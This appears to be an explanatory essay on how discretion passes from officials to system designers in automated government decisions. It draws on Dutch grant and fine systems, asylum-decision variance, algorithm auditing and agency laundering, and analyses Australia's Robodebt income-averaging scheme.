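A human tribunal member could have asked the claimant what she does after forty minutes in a chair, and learned about the two hours she spends lying down. People who make the harm claim, that government gets worse when value judgements move to designers, tend to have cases like hers in mind. But a different member might have seen her drive into the car park and decided that anyone who can drive can work.

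Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe Dutch officials who used their discretion in awarding student grants. The head of the department sometimes concluded that an applicant who arrived by car could pay for his own education. A woman could get a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The officials also phoned students to ask how they were getting on.

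### How discretion moved to designers

The grants department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the decisions the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 they mainly typed in students' forms. By 2002, students were increasingly entering their own details, and the remaining staff maintained the system or answered questions about it. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

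After the officials lost their discretion, the system's designers had to define the law's vague terms and turn them into steps a computer could follow. For example, they chose an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that designers had become policy makers, as the officials had been before them. Politicians approved the budgets and the new laws but never openly debated whether they wanted this change.

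Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning if he made a good impression, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system, a camera recorded the offence and the driver owed a fixed sum whatever the circumstances, even if the sign was missing. This reduced favouritism, but it also made some fines less just. An AI judge needn't be so rigid, since a language model can read a driver's letter about a missing sign. Its designers would still decide whether the letter could change the fine.

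The later study *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that software developers had gained even more discretion and that data analysts had acquired some too. Ministers and senior managers remained formally in control because they still had to approve each change. But in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from decades of accumulated software.

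Designers don't get all the discretion that officials lose. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that discretion accumulates wherever people remain uncertain about how a system will operate. They take the idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied French factories with rules for nearly everything except machine breakdowns. The maintenance workers became powerful because only they could repair the machines. In Los Angeles, an algorithm used survey answers to rank homeless people for housing. The workers who recorded the answers judged the same applicants differently, partly because of the applicants' attitudes. In a disability tribunal, a clerk who summarised medical records for the AI judge could have more influence than anyone intended, and parliament would be even less likely to question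 the clerk than the engineers.

### The case for designers

Asylum decisions show how much can depend on which official a person gets. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined about 140,000 decisions by US immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The court generally assigned cases at random, so stronger cases are an unlikely explanation for the gap. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%.

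Decisions on disability claims also vary by examiner. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance could have had a different outcome with a different examiner. Neither study shows which officials were right. A designer could make every decision consistent by copying the judge who granted 5% of claims, whether or not that judge was right.

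Consistency is therefore a weaker argument for designers' choices than the fact that they can be inspected. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An official who discriminates can give some other reason for the decision, and may even believe it. Investigators can examine an algorithm's training data and objective, then change one fact in a file and run the algorithm again. For example, they could replace "depression" with "arthritis" in 1,000 disability claims, keep every limit on the claimant's ability to work the same, and count how many decisions changed. Researchers had to recruit federal judges to learn that they followed the expected law in only 52% of car accident cases, but a ministry could repeat such a test on its software every night.

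Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors say that this kind of testing works only if the law makes developers keep records and give investigators access. Nobody could extract the decision rules from the Dutch systems, which shows that putting a criterion into software doesn't make it readable. A language model is easy to test this way, but its criteria for a word like "reasonably" aren't written down anywhere.

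Involving an official in an automated decision doesn't always improve it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions complied with the law much more often when software fully supported them. Most errors arose when the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

### One mistake for everyone

Suppose 1,000 people a year are in the same position as the claimant with back pain, and all of them are entitled to the benefit. Seven in ten tribunal members would grant their claims, so assigning the claims at random leads to 300 wrongful refusals. An AI judge refuses all 1,000 if it uses a thirty-minute sitting test, and none if it uses a better test.

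If the designers have a 70% chance of choosing the better test, the average is again 300 wrongful refusals in the first year. But a uniform mistake is easier to correct. If the ministry always replaces a bad test after a year, the AI judge will make an average of 300 wrongful refusals over ten years, compared with 3,000 by the human members. If the designers are under pressure to save money, they might have only a 10% chance of choosing the better test, and the ministry might take five years to admit the mistake. The average is then 4,500, more than the human members' 3,000. Until the test is replaced, a refused claimant who reapplied would get the same answer, whereas a new human member would probably grant her claim.

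Whether designers do better therefore depends on their motives and on how quickly someone corrects them. People can also use an automated system to avoid correction. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering. They imagine a head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without angering the colleagues who teach it. He gives the decision to a committee of people who he knows want to abolish it, and then says that the committee decided. In general, someone launders their agency when:

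1. They are morally responsible for some matter.
2. They give something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, a causal role in it.
3. They present that thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. This obscures how much they caused themselves.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for what happened.

A minister would meet all five conditions if she bought the thirty-minute test to cut spending and told claimants that an objective system had assessed them. If she admitted that she chose the test to save money, she would refuse the same people but would not be laundering her agency. The committee example also shows that agency can be laundered through people as well as through software, so agency laundering is a reason to name whoever chose the criterion, not to prefer officials.

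Another argument for officials is that they can refuse to cooperate. In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy needs officials who challenge their superiors and delay decisions they oppose, because this resistance protects the public from hasty or tyrannical government. He reserves "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support human institutions, and calls a system without such resistance an "algoarchy". Isolated workers who click "approve" all day don't prevent an algoarchy, because they have nobody to argue with. Livermore worries that even a perfect algorithm would concentrate power, so better engineering can't answer his objection.

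However, officials who can delay a cruel policy can also delay a generous one or protect a bad practice. The Dutch officials, for example, could have resisted an order to stop reducing women's grants. Livermore writes that an algorithm will always carry out its orders, but developers now train language models to refuse some requests. This may not reassure him, because an AI company would then decide which government orders its models carry out.

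### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these arguments. Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based their entitlement on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services had long used mismatches between the reported earnings and the tax office's figures to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. Its staff contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

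A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, explained in July 2023 how the scheme changed this procedure, in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department began making people explain the mismatches themselves, first in pilots in 2015 and then through an online system in 2016. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight when this average was too high for the benefit paid.

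Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. In this invented example, the benefit rules let her earn $100 a fortnight and reduce her payment by 50 cents for each dollar above that.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
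| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None, as she received no benefit | $200 |

The system calculates that she owes 13 × $200 = $2,600, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $2,860. She reported her earnings honestly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings all year, but Austaxpolicy points out that it is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

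The department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. By late 2016, it was sending 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. It asked for evidence up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

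The government stopped raising debts on this basis alone in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

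### Was automation at fault?

People chose the averaging rule, and some of them knew it was legally doubtful. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records that two of the six people it investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. According to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, one of the two misled officials preparing the cabinet submission, and the other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who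 investigates complaints about government.

The rule didn't need a computer either. In a 2015 manual version, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. An expert quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, not the machine.

But automation made the rule affordable on a huge scale. At the old rate of review, staff who applied averaging to every file would have reached about 60,000 people in three years, and a phone call would often have revealed that someone had been out of work. The planned savings depended on removing those staff from the process. People were responsible for the wrong, but automation greatly increased the number of victims. Today, software could read payslips and question employers cheaply, which would remove much of the financial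 reason for averaging. A government that wanted the money could still treat a failure to reply as proof of debt.

Human resistance failed as well. Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The Ombudsman examined the system's rules in 2017 and reported that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". These events are awkward for Livermore because human institutions offered the friction he wants, but other people ignored or deceived them. They are also awkward for Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors because the Ombudsman inspected the rules and still missed the illegality.

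The uniform rule did make it easier to repay people once the government conceded. A court declared that averaging couldn't prove a debt, which covered every use of the method, and the department could identify the people it had charged. Victims of the Dutch official who disapproved of cars would have found it much harder to get their money back.

### When each side is right

The four conditions in this table make designers' choices more likely to improve on officials' discretion:

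| Condition | Dutch grant officials | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No, they followed informal customs | No, and debt notices did not explain the calculation |
| Easy to reverse | No, many officials would have had to change their habits | Technically yes, but it took nearly three years after the harm became obvious |
| Open to challenge in a single case | Barely, since there was no independent administrative judge through the 1980s | Yes, but a successful challenge did not change the rule |
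| Set by someone the public can remove | No | Yes, but the public did not know what the minister had approved |

If an AI judge met all four conditions, its designers would probably do better than officials whose unwritten standards differ from one office to the next. If it met none of them, officials would be safer, because different officials would at least make different mistakes. If it met only some, the missing conditions could make the others less useful. Australians voted in May 2019, while the scheme was still running, but they couldn't properly hold ministers responsible for a calculation that the government had misdescribed. Dutch drivers could read the table of speeding fines, but that didn't help a driver on a road where the sign was missing.

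Reversing a rule also helps only if its replacement is better. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that Australia planned to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October, more than two years after it began suspending them over software errors and failures to implement the law. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving its guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

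The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, giving people a clear way to seek review, and considering a body to audit such systems. It also recommended that the benefits agency consult front-line staff when designing new programmes, which would preserve some of the resistance Livermore values. The government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body.

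Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses for people whose circumstances don't fit the rules, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at their case if they ask. The claimant with back pain could then explain the two hours to someone with the power to grant her claim. But another claimant with the same condition might get a stricter official, and one who was too ill to ask would still be assessed on the form alone.
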